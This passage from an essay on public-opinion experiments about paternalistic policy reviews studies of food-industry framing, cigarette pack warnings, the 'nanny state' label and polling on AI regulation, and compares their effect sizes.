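Supporters of a rule can also give a different account of who causes the problem. Ortiz, Zimmerman and Adler (2016), in *Increasing public support for food-industry related, obesity prevention policies*, divided 2,580 American adults into six groups. One group read about how food companies design products, prices and advertising to make people eat more. A second read about the consumer's right to know what is in food, a third about the importance of consumer safety, and a fourth about both. A fifth read all of this material, and a control group read none of it.

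The messages significantly raised support for many of the policies Ortiz and colleagues tested. They probably worked partly because they use the soft paternalist's argument. If a company has engineered someone's appetite, then eating a second bag of crisps is not a fully voluntary choice, and a rule against the company's methods protects the eater's freedom instead of limiting it.

But all four policies were easy cases. They would make companies disclose additives, make them advertise food according to its real nutritional value, ban advertisements for unhealthy food during children's programmes, and put healthier food in schools, hospitals and workplaces. None would stop an adult from buying anything. So the experiment is good evidence that blaming companies increases support for rules that bind companies, but not that it would make a limit on soft drink sizes acceptable. The same caution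 would apply to defending time limits on companion chatbots by describing how companies design them to keep people talking.

### Living with a measure

Diepeveen and colleagues found that people often come to accept rules once they are in force, but it is hard to tell why from polls taken before and after. Hall, Marteau and colleagues (2018) tested one such change experimentally in *Public support for pictorial warnings on cigarette packs*. They recruited 2,149 smokers in North Carolina and California, who brought in their cigarettes every week for four weeks. Staff put large graphic pictures on the packs of half the smokers and small text warnings on those of the rest.

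After a month, support for making picture warnings compulsory averaged 3.35 out of 4 among smokers exposed to them and 3.26 among the rest, so the unpleasant pictures made smokers slightly more favourable to the policy. Smokers who had the pictures found the warnings more effective and talked to other people more about the policy, and both were associated with higher support. They were also more likely to feel annoyed and manipulated, which was associated with lower support. The researchers estimated that this resentment cancelled about half of the gain from the other two effects.

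The experiment randomized who got the pictures but not who resented them, so the estimates for resentment are less secure than the overall result. The smokers were also paid volunteers who had agreed to have warnings put on their packs, and people who would have hated the pictures most had good reason not to take part. Average support for the policy was already 3.2 out of 4 at the start.

Hall and colleagues suggest that governments can expect support for picture warnings on cigarettes to grow after they introduce them. This is plausible for a picture, which a smoker can ignore, but people can only get used to a measure they find tolerable. Drivers lived with the ignition interlock for about a year, and that did not build enough support to keep it.

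### The "nanny state" label

In 2012 an industry-backed group ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* attacking Mayor Michael Bloomberg's plan to limit the size of sugary drinks. It showed him as a matronly nanny looming over the city. In *Talking about a nanny nation*, Chau, Kite and colleagues (2019) studied who uses the phrase "nanny state" and for what purpose. They analysed 81 Australian newspaper articles, from two seven-month periods in 2017 and 2018, that had the phrase in the headline or the first three paragraphs.

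Journalists and columnists accounted for 63% of the uses of the phrase, and politicians for another 19%. Members of the public accounted for only 2%, although the study excluded letters and reader comments, where they would have appeared more often. Papers owned by News Corp Australia carried 53% of the articles, but the company dominates the Australian press, so this doesn't show that its papers use the phrase more readily than others.

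Fourteen articles were about alcohol rules and 11 about road safety, including three on bicycle helmets and only one on motorcycles. Writers also applied "nanny state" to rules on fireworks, knife sales, noise, drones near aircraft and dog mess, which are mostly meant to protect other people. Coggon found the same habit in Britain. Fourteen of the passages attacked the people behind the rules, with terms such as "control freaks" and "Orwellian", and at most nine could pass as favourable to the nanny state.

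Chau and colleagues worry that public health advocates rarely challenge the phrase, but their method could have missed some replies because these often come near the end of an article. The study also doesn't show that the phrase changes anyone's mind. The researchers themselves cite a national survey in which 80% of Australians agreed that the government sometimes needs to make laws to stop people from harming themselves.

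There appears to be no published experiment on the "nanny state" label itself. A simple one would give two randomly assigned groups the same description of a helmet law and add, for one of them, that critics call it the work of a nanny state. If the phrase has an effect, it might make readers think about losing a choice, or conservatives might just take it as a cue to which side they are supposed to be on. To separate these explanations, researchers would also have to vary who uses the phrase. If conservatives reacted to it only when a conservative said it, it would be more a sponsor cue than an argument about paternalism.

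### Experiments on AI regulation

The best experimental evidence on AI regulation concerns its purpose. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in seven countries, including the United States, to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, relied on government or technology firms, and operated nationally or internationally. This design, called a conjoint experiment, combines the features at random to show how much each one affects people's choices, whatever the others are.

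Safety had by far the largest effect. People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56% of the time and proposals that favoured innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps between government and company control and between international and national rules were only about three points each. Americans preferred safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules. On average, participants rated even the less popular kinds of proposal favourably.

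The study also bears on the complaint that safety rules come from elites. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else, but they were keener on government control. If this is right, a populist who attacks AI safety as an elite project would be attacking something that ordinary people want even more than elites do. Attacking the agency in charge of it might work better.

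Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Their proposals would not have stopped anyone from using a chatbot, so the results have little bearing on whether people would see limits on users as paternalistic. They also did not attach a price, a delay or a politician's name to the proposals.

No experiment appears to have varied which party sponsors an AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-wing and right-wing participants had similar preferences, but agreement on proposals without sponsors doesn't show how people would react to a bill from the rival party. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no difference between liberals and conservatives until they added a partisan cue, after which the two groups' views diverged.

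AI policy may have been too new for such cues to spread. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of state legislators, found broad bipartisan support in the early period, even for types of regulation one would expect to be controversial. It lists several things that could end this support, including rival definitions of the problem, disagreement over policy tools and the involvement of particular interest groups. By late 2026, national politicians were already introducing some of these.

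#### Message tests

Pollsters have tested many messages about AI, but few of these tests are strict experiments. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that between 59% and 78% of respondents supported federal oversight across eight questions, with the lowest support for national security tests of the most capable models. Some questions offered a choice between two policies, while others asked people to support or oppose one. Because the policies and the type of question changed along with the wording, the 19-point range doesn't measure the effect of framing.

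For the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, pollsters asked voters to rate statements by prominent people such as Sam Altman, shown in random order and without the speakers' names. The random order kept any statement from benefiting from its place in the list. But because no voter saw the names, the survey can't show how knowing the speaker affects ratings. Showing the names to half of the voters would have tested this.

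Message tests are more useful for learning which objections occur to people. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that participants worried about incompetent enforcement, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. The claim that AI makes people dumber did badly because users didn't think it was happening to them, while a warning that AI is "dehumanizing" did much better. People seem to resist a message that presents them as the problem, much as Danish smokers resisted laws aimed at smokers.

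Two registered experiments from 2026 may fill some of the gaps. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* describes a plan to study 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. Groups of that size are large enough to detect an effect as large as Lundgren and Tallberg's, but far too small to detect an effect of four points. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, plans to have some participants reflect on their economic identity and others on their cultural identity, then test whether their opinions on AI change.

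#### How the effects compare

These experiments measured opinion on different scales. Dividing each difference by the overall spread of answers gives a rough common unit.

| Experiment | What changed | Difference | Standard deviations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | Informing someone or restricting him | 55 points | 1.1 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bush or Obama as enforcer, for the strongest partisans | Ratings on a combined scale | 0.5 to 0.6 |
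| Lundgren and Tallberg | Safety or innovation as the aim of AI rules | 12 points | 0.24 |
| Hall and colleagues | Four weeks of pictures on cigarette packs | 0.09 on a four-point scale | 0.1 |
| Reynolds and colleagues | Being told that a policy works | 3 to 5 points | 0.06 to 0.1 |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Government or company control of AI | About 3 points | 0.06 |

The figures for Bush and Obama apply only to people at the ends of the political scale, and moderates reacted much less. A forced choice between two proposals can also make a mild preference look strong. Even so, what a measure does and who is behind it seem to matter more than telling people that it works, which is the approach safety officials have mostly relied on.

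### From the survey to the campaign

In an experiment, researchers show people a message and usually ask their opinion moments later. In a real campaign, most voters never read the message, and many who do will have forgotten it by the time they vote, which would make the real effects smaller. But a campaign can also repeat its message for months, as Jerry Williams did on Boston radio, and a ten-minute experiment can't measure the effect of that repetition. Among these studies, Hall and colleagues' had the longest exposure, at four weeks.

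Most of the participants also heard only one side. Ortiz and colleagues told people how food companies engineer tastes, but no food company replied that adults can decide what to eat. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, came closer to a real debate. It asked 1,202 adults that summer to judge arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before giving their own opinion. The arguments in favour convinced 74% to 81% of them, and 74% went on to support the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Support evidently remained high after an orderly presentation of the other side. But everyone heard both sides, so the survey can't show how much the counter-arguments reduced support, and the researchers were not trying to defeat the treaty.

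Real partisan cues are also more mixed than those in experiments. Treger's participants learned that a legislator from one party was the sponsor. A voter following the debate over the FRONTIER Act would find a Republican and a Democrat sponsoring it, other Democrats calling it too weak, a Republican president who had dismissed the danger, and AI companies on several sides. These cues might cancel out, or people might notice only the one from the politician they like or dislike most. As more voters learn where the parties stand, experiments will also become harder to interpret, because participants meant to receive no cue will already have heard one on the news.

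Nearly all these studies measured opinions, which take little effort to express. Legislators who repealed helmet laws were responding to people who gave up a day to come to the capitol, and a message that raises mild approval by four points may not bring anyone there. Wang's experiment should come a little closer to measuring commitment, because participants will also divide donations among organisations that deal with different effects of AI.
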